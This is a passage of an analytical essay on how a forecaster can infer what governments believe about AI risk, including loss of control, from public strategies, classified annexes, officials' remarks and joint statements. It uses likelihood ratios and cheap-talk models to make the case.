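Ken Klippenstein, an independent American journalist, made an unusually explicit argument of this kind in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (14 September 2026). He advised readers alarmed by talk of human extinction to listen to the spy agencies instead, and quoted three sentences from the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment. In one, the agencies call it essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI. In another, they call for careful engineering to limit the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. The last is a remark in the foreword that AI and quantum computing will significantly affect national security. Klippenstein wrote that these are the "sum total" of what the agencies say about the dangers of AI. He pointed out that they do not mention extinction, superintelligence or a machine uprising, and concluded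 that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats.

His starting premise, that the assessment is the agencies' official account of national security threats, is sound.

The "sum total" premise is false. In the introduction to the technology pages, the agencies write that AI and quantum technologies open up "new risks across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests". Klippenstein does not quote this passage, which contradicts his summary more directly than anything he does quote. He also leaves out Gabbard's testimony about machines that might act against Americans' interests. She told the House the next day that she was giving the agencies' assessments and not her personal views, so a full count of the agencies' statements should include her testimony. Two of the sentences he does quote are about keeping machines under control, which does not fit the view that AI only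 magnifies old threats.

The assessment does not mention human extinction, even in its pages on nuclear weapons. The closest the agencies come is a warning that the war in Ukraine could grow into "an existential threat to the Homeland". If they don't discuss nuclear war in terms of extinction, they would probably avoid the word for AI even if they thought it apt. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and should barely change an estimate of whether the agencies believe AI could cause extinction.

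Klippenstein also assumes, without saying so, that agencies worried about an AI catastrophe would have put it in this report. He gives one good reason to believe this, that the agencies are "far from immune to threat inflation", so their restraint on AI is more surprising than it would be from a cautious body. The report's passage on a quantum computer that hasn't been built is another good reason. But the report focuses on the coming year, which is a strong reason to doubt the assumption.

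For silence to lower a 30% estimate that agencies believe there is a danger to below 5%, silence must be more than eight times as likely without that belief as with it. Even if agencies without the belief were certain to be silent, agencies with it would have to mention the danger at least 88% of the time. That rate is hard to accept for a short public report about the next twelve months. Even if we accepted it, we would still have to decide whether the agencies see no danger or have not studied the question.

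Klippenstein supports his reading with two other documents. One is the Department of Homeland Security's latest threat assessment, which describes AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats. It dates from autumn 2024, so it is poor evidence of what anyone in government thought about AI two years later.

The other is the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government. In another version of the article, Klippenstein explains that a 2022 law required the executive branch to examine everything that might end civilisation over the next thirty years. Leaving a risk out of this document would therefore be informative. But RAND's researchers did discuss AI. They wrote that it adds chaos to problems people already face, and that chaos "does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI". They were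 claiming that existing systems are enough to do harm, which does not imply that superintelligent ones would be safe.

Klippenstein also cites a companion RAND study of whether AI might cause extinction through engineered pathogens, geo-engineering or nuclear war. He reports major physical and operational obstacles to all three. The study is direct evidence that some serious researchers think extinction would be hard to bring about, which helps his case about the danger itself. It is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies believe, because they did not write it.

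The evidence does support a narrower conclusion, that in March 2026 the agencies did not publicly endorse warnings of extinction or place AI among their top concerns for the homeland. The Pentagon's rejection of the extinction warning, which Constantin reported four days before Klippenstein's article appeared, would have better supported a claim of official scepticism.

### Scharre's inference from one line

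Readers can also make too much of a sentence that is present. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024) is a copy of Biden's October 2024 memorandum with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Early on, just after a sentence on the possible effects of people misusing AI, the memorandum acknowledges that poorly safeguarded AI could do harm "even without malicious intent". Paul Scharre, the centre's director of studies, called this line significant. He noted that much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind competitors and the need for the government to adopt AI faster.

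This is good likelihood reasoning, even though Scharre gives no numbers. A White House that cared only about speed would have had little reason to admit that the technology could cause accidental harm. Statements that work against a document's main purpose should usually get more weight than statements that support it.

His premise about the memorandum's purpose is only partly right, however. The full title includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", and Biden issued the memorandum to fulfil an instruction in his own 2023 executive order on safe and secure AI. A drafter given that title and instruction would probably have written something about accidents whatever the president or his advisers believed. Even a manager who expected no serious trouble from AI could agree with the line that harm might occur without sufficient protections.

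The line is fair evidence that the official position recognised unintended harm, which is all that Scharre claims. It is much weaker evidence that Biden's advisers feared loss of control, because a targeting error or a faulty medical system would also be a harmful outcome without malicious intent. If the line were 90% likely from a White House that took loss of control seriously and 80% likely from one that didn't, it would raise a 30% estimate that Biden's did to about 33%.

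The same memorandum contains stronger evidence. Caleb Withers, another commentator, singled out its order to the Commerce Department on testing models before release. Following that order takes staff and time, which a sentence about harmful outcomes does not. But testers check whether a model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and also look for signs that it might resist control, so we can't tell from the order which of these worried the White House most.

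### The objection that the numbers are invented

All the probabilities used so far are guesses, and a critic could fairly object that multiplying them only makes them look scientific. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly says that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. It also notes that people who quote such odds don't agree on what they are estimating, since some mean literal extinction and others include lesser catastrophes. The forecaster faces this problem too, because one official may call a risk serious at 1% and another only at 20%.

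But her question is easier than the one Axios discusses. She has to estimate how officials write, and she can draw on decades of earlier reports, some of which she can compare with records that governments released later. She would still be guessing if she avoided numbers. Scharre's word "significant" implies a ratio well above 1, and Klippenstein's conclusion implies one close to zero. Putting figures on these judgements lets people argue about them.

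These numbers are guesses, so the next table gives a range for each to show which conclusions hold throughout. The starting estimates run from 10% to 50%, and the likelihood ratio varies widely.

| Evidence | Range for the ratio | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on human control in a strategy | 1.2 to 4 | 12% to 31% | 55% to 80% |
| Silence in a one-year report | 0.7 to 1 | 7% to 10% | 41% to 50% |
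| Silence in a list of every serious threat | 0.05 to 0.33 | under 1% to 4% | 5% to 25% |

The sentence on human control doesn't justify concluding that the leaders probably think loss of control is serious. After reading it, the forecaster could reasonably put the probability anywhere between 12% and 80%, depending mostly on her starting estimate. The sentence raises the estimate in every case, but she can't claim much more than that.

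Silence in a one-year report lowers the estimate by at most nine points, so Klippenstein's inference fails across the whole range, and defending it would require a ratio well outside that range. Silence in a complete list leaves the estimate at 25% or less, so a reader who found a complete list that omitted the belief could reasonably conclude that the leaders probably did not hold it.

Anyone who thinks the ranges are too narrow can widen them until a conclusion changes, then judge whether the values required are plausible. To raise the forecaster's estimate from 30% to above 50%, the sentence on human control would need a likelihood ratio above 2.3. If an indifferent agency would publish it 30% of the time, a worried one would have to publish it more than 70% of the time.

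## What classified annexes and secret versions hold back

Governments keep some of their national security writing secret, so a forecaster who finds no mention of loss of control in a public strategy may suspect that a secret part mentions it. How reasonable that suspicion is depends on how officials decided what to keep secret.

Officials sometimes put a document's most sensitive passages in a classified annex. The public part is complete in itself and usually mentions the annex. Other public texts, such as Britain's National Risk Register, summarize a longer secret original, and American law now allows the President to do the same with the national security strategy. Officials may also write a public text separately, for its own purpose, while a secret document on the same subject exists.

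Drafters move a passage to a classified annex when they have a reason to hide it. They may cut a passage from a public summary for the same reason, or just to save space. If the public text was written separately, they may never have considered including the passage.

The kind of information that officials withhold matters as well.

| Withheld | Usual reason | Effect on an outside reader |
|---|---|---|
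| Sources | To protect informants and intercepted communications | She can't check how good the evidence is, but usually still sees the judgement |
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Rivals could exploit them | She learns little from silence, because worried and unworried officials would both keep quiet |
| Named targets | To avoid warning them or upsetting diplomacy | She may think officials have no particular country or group in mind |
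| Confidence levels | To save space, or to sound sure | She takes a tentative judgement for a firm one |
| Dissent | To present a single position | She takes a majority for a consensus |

Naming a country can spoil a negotiation, and revealing an informant can get someone killed, but it is harder to see what damage publishing the words "low confidence" could do. When officials leave confidence levels or dissent out of a public version, they are usually choosing how a judgement should sound.

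A missing name is the easiest omission for readers to fill in. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that President Biden's October 2024 memorandum never names China, although most of it is about how to outcompete China.

### The Iraq estimate and the white paper

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on authorising war with Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on the country's weapons programmes. US intelligence agencies had just completed a secret National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement, and readers took the white paper for its public version. The government released parts of the secret estimate after the invasion, and Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two documents in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004).

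The CIA's white paper on Iraq dropped the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings of the secret estimate. In the estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had some lethal and incapacitating biological agents, while the white paper stated this as fact. The white paper does not mention that the Department of Energy, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau had all disagreed with parts of the estimate. Where agencies differed, it says that "most analysts" held a view.

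The CIA also left out a box in which the agencies rated their confidence in their main judgements. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The white paper also omitted their view that he was unlikely to attack the United States unless he feared for his regime. This was probably the most important judgement in the estimate for a senator deciding whether to support an invasion, because an invasion was the most likely thing to make him fear for it.

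The Senate Intelligence Committee reached much the same conclusions in July 2004, finding that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The committee gave a section of its 511-page report to the differences between the white paper and the secret estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. It found that the CIA had omitted dissents, overstated how much it knew about Iraq's stockpiles and, in one case, inserted threatening language that the secret estimate did not contain. Mathews and Miller list two such additions, both about possible attacks on American soil. A press account archived by Global Policy Forum describes another lost caveat, an admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

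Some of the changes arguably made the white paper milder than the secret estimate. Mathews and Miller note, for example, that it left out the agencies' judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The CIA may have had sources to protect. But the changes that mattered most for the vote made the threat look more certain than the agencies thought it was.

A senator who read the secret estimate would have better understood what the agencies believed, but would not have got an accurate picture of Iraq. Kerr (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that the committee found the estimate's main judgements were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. Even with the estimate's caveats, the agencies had failed to explain their uncertainty to policymakers.

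The white paper may not have been a summary. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, found a draft dated July 2002, but Congress did not insist on an estimate until September. So the CIA was drafting the public text before the agencies had written the judgements it supposedly summarised. An outsider in 2002 had no way of knowing this and would have assumed that the two documents differed only where secrecy required it.

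Britain published its own dossier on Iraq in September 2002, drawing on secret assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that agrees the British government's intelligence judgements. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the official review of the intelligence behind it. In July 2004, he and his colleagues reported that the committee's warnings about how limited the intelligence was were lost in the dossier. They concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. They also thought that publishing it in the committee's name had led readers to put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

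The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's team concluded that the committee should not have included this claim in either the public dossier or its own secret assessment without explaining what kind of weapon it was thought to refer to.

John Prados of the National Security Archive was harsher. He compared a declassified draft of the dossier with the final text and concluded that the two governments had worked together to build public support for the invasion. Butler's team found no deliberate distortion in the committee's secret assessments. Both findings can be true, because others can use an honest assessment to make a case. For inferring beliefs, the motive matters less than the fact that both governments expressed more certainty in public than their analysts had.

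### The Indo-Pacific framework

In December 2017, the Trump White House published a national security strategy in which it accused China of seeking to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. Early in 2018, the President approved a secret framework for the same region. Robert O'Brien, his national security adviser, released it in January 2021, about two decades before it was due to become public and days before the administration left office.

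The public strategy included most of what officials thought about China's aims, but much less about their own plans. In the framework, they wrote that the United States should be able to deny China lasting control of the air and sea inside the "first island chain", which includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and to defend Taiwan and the other places along it. In public, the White House had promised only to help Taiwan meet its legitimate defence needs, in line with the One China policy. It had also publicly welcomed India as a rising power and partner, but secretly planned to speed up that rise to counterbalance China.

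The framework assumes that China seeks to dominate technologies such as AI and will use them to serve authoritarian rule. The public strategy lists AI among the technologies the United States should prioritize, and warns that rivals will combine it with personal data for intelligence purposes. A reader who inferred from the public strategy in 2017 that the White House was worried about a rival's AI would have been right.

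This result is more encouraging than the Iraq case, but O'Brien chose to release the framework, and he kept some passages blacked out. An outgoing administration is more likely to publish a secret document that makes its public record look consistent than one that makes it look dishonest.

On Iraq, the American and British governments wanted support for a war, and their public texts overstated how sure they were of the threat. On the Indo-Pacific, the White House described the threat accurately but understated what it was prepared to do about it. In both cases, the public text was a fair guide to the subjects that worried officials, but not to how sure they were or what they intended.

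Officials who want money to compete with China have a reason to make China's progress in AI sound certain, while those who want their own agencies to adopt AI quickly have a reason to leave out doubts about whether it works. The same public text may therefore overstate the danger from a rival's AI and understate the danger from the government's own.

### The two American memoranda on AI

In the first paragraph of his October 2024 memorandum, President Biden wrote that a classified annex addressed further sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI". The memorandum, known as NSM-25, is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On a call with reporters the evening before publication, a senior official said that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary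 threats", according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024). Maher Bitar, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, had already said in June 2024 that part of the memorandum would remain classified, according to CSIS.

Nobody on the press call could check this description, and the word "primarily" allows for other subjects. But the White House had no obvious need to describe the contents, and everyone with access to the annex, including the next administration's staff, would have known if the description was false.

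The public part of NSM-25 orders the Commerce Department to test advanced models and lists "system autonomy" as a risk alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's White House was therefore willing to say openly that it thought autonomy worth testing for. It also told other agencies to carry out classified testing in their own fields, so it expected some results to be secret. The annex and the secret test results are therefore more likely to cover which systems failed, how, and what a hostile state could do with them than a general worry that AI might escape control.

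The forecaster can roughly estimate how much an annex should weaken an inference from silence. In the last section's example of a strategy with a general passage on AI, leaders who believed that loss of control was a serious risk had a 60% chance of mentioning it, and leaders who didn't had a 30% chance. Silence therefore lowered the estimated probability that leaders held this belief from 30% to 20%. Suppose that a quarter of the believing leaders who would have mentioned the risk in public put it in the annex instead. Their chance of mentioning it in public falls to 45%, and silence lowers the estimate only to about 25%. Silence would stop lowering the estimate only if half of them moved it to the annex.

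The existence of a classified annex is very weak evidence that a government fears losing control of AI, because officials have plenty to keep secret about military and intelligence uses of AI whether or not they have that fear. Suppose 95% of governments that have the fear would write an annex, and 90% of governments that don't would also write one. Learning that an annex exists would then raise a 30% estimate that a government has the fear to about 31%.

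Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the agencies to adopt AI faster and wrote that a classified annex "will be issued within 90 days", or by 3 September. The White House can issue the annex without announcing it, so a lack of news doesn't show that it does not exist. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* noted that its contents are not public. Trump revealed even less about the subject than Biden had, writing only that the annex would address "sensitive national security issues".

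Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) argues that the memorandum's most consequential question, what autonomous weapons may do, is being answered in a classified annex that nobody outside the administration has seen. But the memorandum promises the annex in one paragraph and addresses autonomous weapons in another, which directs the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on those weapons. The Pentagon has published earlier versions of that directive. The annex and the update are both due within 90 days, which may explain the mistake.

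In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials at the Council on Foreign Relations, treat the weapons update as a separate and still unknown matter. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, thinks a new version could be easier for the public to understand. He also sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda, despite Trump's attack on his predecessors. If the public parts are mostly alike, the safest guess is that the annexes are too, though Trump's team may have used its annex for something Biden's didn't.

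The 2026 memorandum also contains public orders on control. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must prioritize research on these qualities. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. These orders suggest that the White House doesn't regard the subject as secret. They are much weaker evidence of what it believes about AI risk, since commanders also want ordinary equipment, such as trucks, to be controllable.

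### Britain's two risk assessments

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a National Risk Register based on it. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years, and of deliberate attacks over two years. In 2021, a House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the process and asked for more of it to be public. The government said that the 2023 register followed the secret assessment more closely than earlier editions and left out only the most sensitive information.

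The 2023 register had no scored scenario for AI. It treated AI as a chronic risk, a continuing problem rather than a sudden emergency, to be assessed through a separate process. The secret assessment might contain an AI scenario that officials removed before publication, but the published material makes some kinds of scenario less likely than others.

Secrecy is most useful against hostile people. A detailed scenario for an attack on the power grid could help an attacker, so officials have good reason to blur it or leave it out. The register includes the likelihood of floods and pandemics, which nobody can exploit. If officials had scored an accidental loss of control over an AI system, they would have had less reason to hide it than a scenario of terrorists using AI to design a weapon. The lack of an accident scenario in the public register is therefore better evidence of what the secret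 register contains than the lack of an attack scenario. It isn't conclusive, since ministers might have kept an accident scenario out of the public register for fear of alarming people or offending an AI company.

Even if the secret assessment contained no such scenario, the people who wrote it might still think AI is very dangerous. A disaster they expected in fifteen years would fall outside a five-year window, and they may leave AI out of the scoring because chronic risks are treated separately, however dangerous they think it is.

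### Senator Warner's remark

Secret information also reaches the public when someone who has heard a briefing repeats part of it. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, at a Senate banking committee hearing. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in a matter of hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command.

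International Business Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. It also mentioned the administration's sudden decision, a day after the hearing, to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but over the following weekend social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. There had been no outside intrusion. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal test, in which a team simulates an attack to find weaknesses.

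Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then cautioned against taking the remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and said he should have added caveats. Joshi is an informed journalist, but he was judging what was plausible and had not seen the results.

On 23 June, an unnamed official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic had worked with the intelligence agencies on tests and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

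| Speaker | Audience | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rudd | Warner | Unknown, except as Warner repeated it |
| Warner, 11 June | A public Senate hearing | The model broke into almost all classified systems within hours |
| Joshi | Readers of his posts on X | It would be a mistake to read the remark literally |
| Unnamed official, 23 June | Associated Press | The model found certain vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them |

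The public can rely only on what Warner and the official both said, which is that a test took place and that the model quickly found weaknesses in highly secure systems. "Almost all" rests on Warner's memory of what Rudd told him. Rudd might have said that the model could have broken in, or he might have been talking only about the systems in the test. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, so he had a reason to choose the most dramatic version. The official may have had a reason to choose the mildest, since agencies don't like to publicize weaknesses in their own networks. The news reports and posts that repeated Warner's claim add no evidence, because they all rest on the same sentence.

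Even so, the remark is stronger evidence than most sentences in a strategy, because Warner publicly named a serving general as his source, and the general could have disputed the claim. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability that the head of the NSA thinks current AI models make classified networks much easier to attack. If such a remark is three times as likely to surface when he thinks so as when he doesn't, her estimate rises to about 56%. Joshi's caution is a reason to use a ratio of three rather than, say, ten.

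The remark provides almost no evidence about loss of control, because by every account people chose the targets and told the model to look for weaknesses, and it did what they wanted. It is relevant to misuse and to the danger from a rival with a similar tool. It also shows what kind of AI information the agencies hold back. The NSA's annual public contribution to a threat assessment could include a general warning about AI and hacking, but not a list of its own networks that had failed a test.

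The public may soon learn less about such tests. International Business Times reported that the government body that vets advanced models had recently been told to stop publishing its reports. If that is right, readers can't now infer anything about a model's performance from the lack of a published report.

### Could an annex contain anything?

Some readers conclude that public documents are useless, because a secret annex might contradict every line of them, and there is a precedent for this worry. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law whose text was public. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the government had used the law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

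But Wyden's warning is also a reason to think such secrets leave traces. Members of the intelligence committees receive classified briefings, and some say as much as they legally can when they think the public is being misled. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, pressed the CIA to declassify parts of the Iraq estimate. On 7 October, before the vote, the agency released the most important judgement the white paper had left out, that Iraq seemed for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States.

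Briefed legislators are an imperfect check on whether secret versions match public ones. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary of the Iraq estimate. Legislators can also keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of prosecution. Their silence is fairly good evidence that an annex doesn't contradict the public text on matters they care about, but poor evidence about details that few of them would notice.

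Large secret actions are easier to rule out than secret opinions. Congress has to appropriate the money, and the government normally publishes the total for national intelligence, though it hides most of the breakdown. A secret programme to build the most advanced AI would need chips, electricity and scarce specialists, and suppliers and competitors would notice where they were going. An order restraining AI companies would have to reach their staff, many of whom have no security clearance. By contrast, a dozen analysts could write a secret estimate that AI will probably escape human control within ten years, and the only expense would be their salaries. So the forecaster can be fairly confident that the American government has no large secret programme to prevent a loss of control, but she can't rule out a secret estimate that such a programme is needed.

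Trump's staff could read the classified annex to Biden's AI memorandum, and had a strong reason to publicise anything in it that made Biden look foolish or dishonest. In his own memorandum, Trump accused previous administrations of undue bureaucracy and of creating dependence on single vendors, but both complaints were about public policies. This is weak evidence that the annex held nothing embarrassing, since exposing it could have revealed secrets that the new administration wanted to keep.

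Declassified documents give some idea of what a secret version usually contains. The Iraq estimate made the white paper's main claims with the doubts and dissents left in, and the Indo-Pacific framework combined the public strategy's view of China with military aims. Neither was about a danger that the public text had left out altogether. These are only two cases, and governments choose most of what they release, so an annex on AI might be an exception. But a claim that the annex reverses its public text needs some evidence beyond the annex's secrecy.

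The public may have to wait a long time to learn what the classified annexes on AI say. The US government released parts of the Iraq estimate within ten months, but only after the invasion had made them a scandal. The Indo-Pacific framework would have stayed secret until the 2040s without O'Brien's decision to release it. The AI annexes written in 2024 and 2026 could easily stay secret for longer.

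## Words written for allies, rivals and voters

Officials also decide what to say in public documents, and what to leave out, for reasons other than secrecy. They may want an ally to spend money, a rival to hesitate or a senator to vote for a budget. A forecaster who wants to know what a government believes about AI has to ask whom it was addressing and what it wanted from them.

### How much cheap talk can convey

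Economists call a statement cheap talk if its author loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such a statement. A speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener, who then decides what to do. The message can convey more when their interests are closer, and it conveys nothing when they are too far apart.

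Suppose a cyber agency privately rates the danger from AI-assisted hacking on a scale from 0 to 100, and a company wants to match its security spending to the true rating. The agency doesn't pay for the security, so it always wants the company to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. If the company believed the agency's number, the agency would add 10. The company would learn to subtract 10, and the agency would then add more, so the company can't rely on any exact figure.

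The company can still believe a rougher message. If all ratings were equally likely beforehand, the agency can truthfully say whether its rating is above or below 30. The company will act as if the danger is 15 when it hears "below" and 65 when it hears "above", the middle of each range. An agency whose rating is exactly 30 wants the company to act on 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer either message. An agency with a lower rating does better by saying "below", and one with a higher rating does better by saying "above".

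The agency could use up to seven distinct messages if it wanted 1 extra point, and up to three if it wanted 5. If it wanted 25 or more, the company would learn nothing from its messages. So an agency that uses a vague phrase like "serious risk" isn't necessarily being evasive, because that may be the most precise wording its readers have reason to believe.

Governments can convey more by accepting a loss, or the risk of one, to send a message. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending something up front that it won't get back, as when it moves troops to a border. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to be penalized later if it backs down, as when a president publicly promises to defend an ally and voters would punish him for breaking his word. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average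 by tying their hands, but they also run a higher risk of war. A government worried about AI could sink costs by building a testing laboratory, or tie its hands by promising to publish the test results by a certain date.

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, gets its meaning from an understanding between sender and receiver, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers think is tied to a government's real abilities or intentions, so it is hard to fake. If a defence ministry praised AI to its allies but banned it from its own nuclear command network, the ban would be an index, and it would be informative even if the ministry never imagined that outsiders would hear of it. But a government that knows outsiders are watching an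 index may start to stage that behaviour.

### One statement, two listeners

Governments' public statements usually reach more than one audience. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied how a second listener changes what a speaker can credibly say.

In an AI version of their model, a government privately rates AI risk either high or low. An ally will pay for joint testing of AI models if it thinks the government rates the risk high. A government that does rate it high gains 3 from the testing, while one that rates it low loses 1, because the testing delays sales of its companies' products. A rival that is bargaining with the government over limits on AI is also listening. If the rival thinks the government rates the risk high, it will demand more in return for a deal, such as access to advanced chips. The government then loses 2, whatever it privately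 believes.

| Private view | Public message | Effect through the ally | Effect through the rival | Total | Total if the rival's demands cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | "High" | +3 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| High | "Low" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | "High" | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Low | "Low" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival's demands would reduce the government's payoff by 2, a worried government does better by saying "high" and an unworried one by saying "low", so each tells the truth and both the ally and the rival can believe it. If the government spoke only to the rival, it would say "low" whatever it thought, and the rival would ignore it. Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline, because the ally's presence keeps the government honest with the rival.

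If a worried government would lose 5 to the rival's demands, it does better by saying "low" in public. An unworried government would also say "low", so neither listener learns anything from the public statement. The government would still tell the ally the truth in private, because a worried government gains 3 by saying "high" and an unworried one loses 1. Farrell and Gibbons use the term subversion for cases like this, where a government would be truthful in private but not in public. In this example, it happens whenever the rival can extract more than 3, which is what testing is worth to a worried government. If the worried government expects its ally to leak, it has the same reason to say "low" in private.

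The ally could instead be a legislature that will vote money for AI security if it thinks the risk is high. The money is worth 3 to a worried ministry and 1 to an unworried one, which still values it because ministries like bigger budgets. In private, either ministry would say "high" to the legislators and "low" to the rival. In public, saying "high" also brings demands from the rival, which leave either ministry worse off by 2. The worried ministry would therefore gain 1 by saying "high" and the unworried one would lose 1, so the public statement is honest even though neither private one would have been.

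This is a reason not to assume that officials are more candid in private. A minister briefing a friendly committee in secret can exaggerate without a rival hearing it. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that each listener knows what the government stands to gain, though outsiders often don't.

### The Five Eyes statement

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence closely as the Five Eyes. On 22 June 2026, the heads of their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning to business. They expected advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both cyber attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

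Six officials signed the statement. Four run the national cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The two Americans were the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and the head of the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate. No minister signed, and neither did the general who runs the NSA. The statement is therefore good evidence of the six cyber agencies' official position, but weaker evidence of what presidents and prime ministers think.

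The agencies gave boards and executives five practical instructions: limit unnecessary access and connections, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for breaches. They conceded that these actions "are not new". The agencies also asked software vendors to act now and work together, but only in the closing lines. They didn't ask AI companies to test or hold back their models, and they promised no money or staff of their own.

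A joint signature takes some effort, because every agency has to clear the text. It also puts a named official's reputation behind a forecast with a time frame, which commits the signatories a little. But it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took "months" to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, which the agencies didn't write. Near the end of the statement, they made the much milder claim that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Because the forecast can be read in several ways, none of the six signatories is likely to have to admit a mistake.

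The agencies have a motive to sound urgent. Companies pay for security and the agencies don't, so the agencies want companies to spend more than they otherwise would. CyberScoop noted that the advice has largely stayed the same for decades. An agency that expected AI to have little effect might still cite it to get executives to reread old advice.

Still, writing "soon" instead of "months" would have been enough to make that case. Suppose that agencies that expected a transformation within months would publish such a sentence 40% of the time, and agencies that expected it to take years would do so 10% of the time. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 30% estimate that the agencies expected it within months to about 63%.

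The forecaster can't apply that ratio once for each of the six signatures, because they aren't independent warnings. The agencies agreed on one text and say they share threat information deeply, so they probably relied on much of the same evidence. The extra signatures mainly show that none of the other agencies objected strongly enough to stop publication.

CyberScoop pointed out that the statement cites no secret sources. But at least one signatory probably had secret information, since the NSA's chief reportedly knew of the test on classified systems that Senator Warner had described eleven days earlier. That test is arguably stronger evidence of what NSA officials believed than anything in the joint statement.

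The timing also suggests an audience that the agencies didn't name. Ten days earlier, the American government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The Five Eyes agencies urged companies in all five countries to use AI in their defences without mentioning the dispute. The signatories may have wanted to show that the alliance was still working, which would be a reason to sign regardless of what they thought about the timeline.

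Others then used the warning for their own purposes. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that it underscored how close China was to matching American AI, though the agencies had not mentioned China or any other country. They hadn't mentioned loss of control either, but a cyber agency writing to company boards about hackers would have little reason to, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from that omission.

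### Two accounts of one dialogue

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session was part of a round of trade talks in the United States. So Xi Jinping and Trump were strengthening an existing dialogue when they met in Washington that week.

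The United States and China each published their own account of what they agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is seventh of eight items.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
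| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
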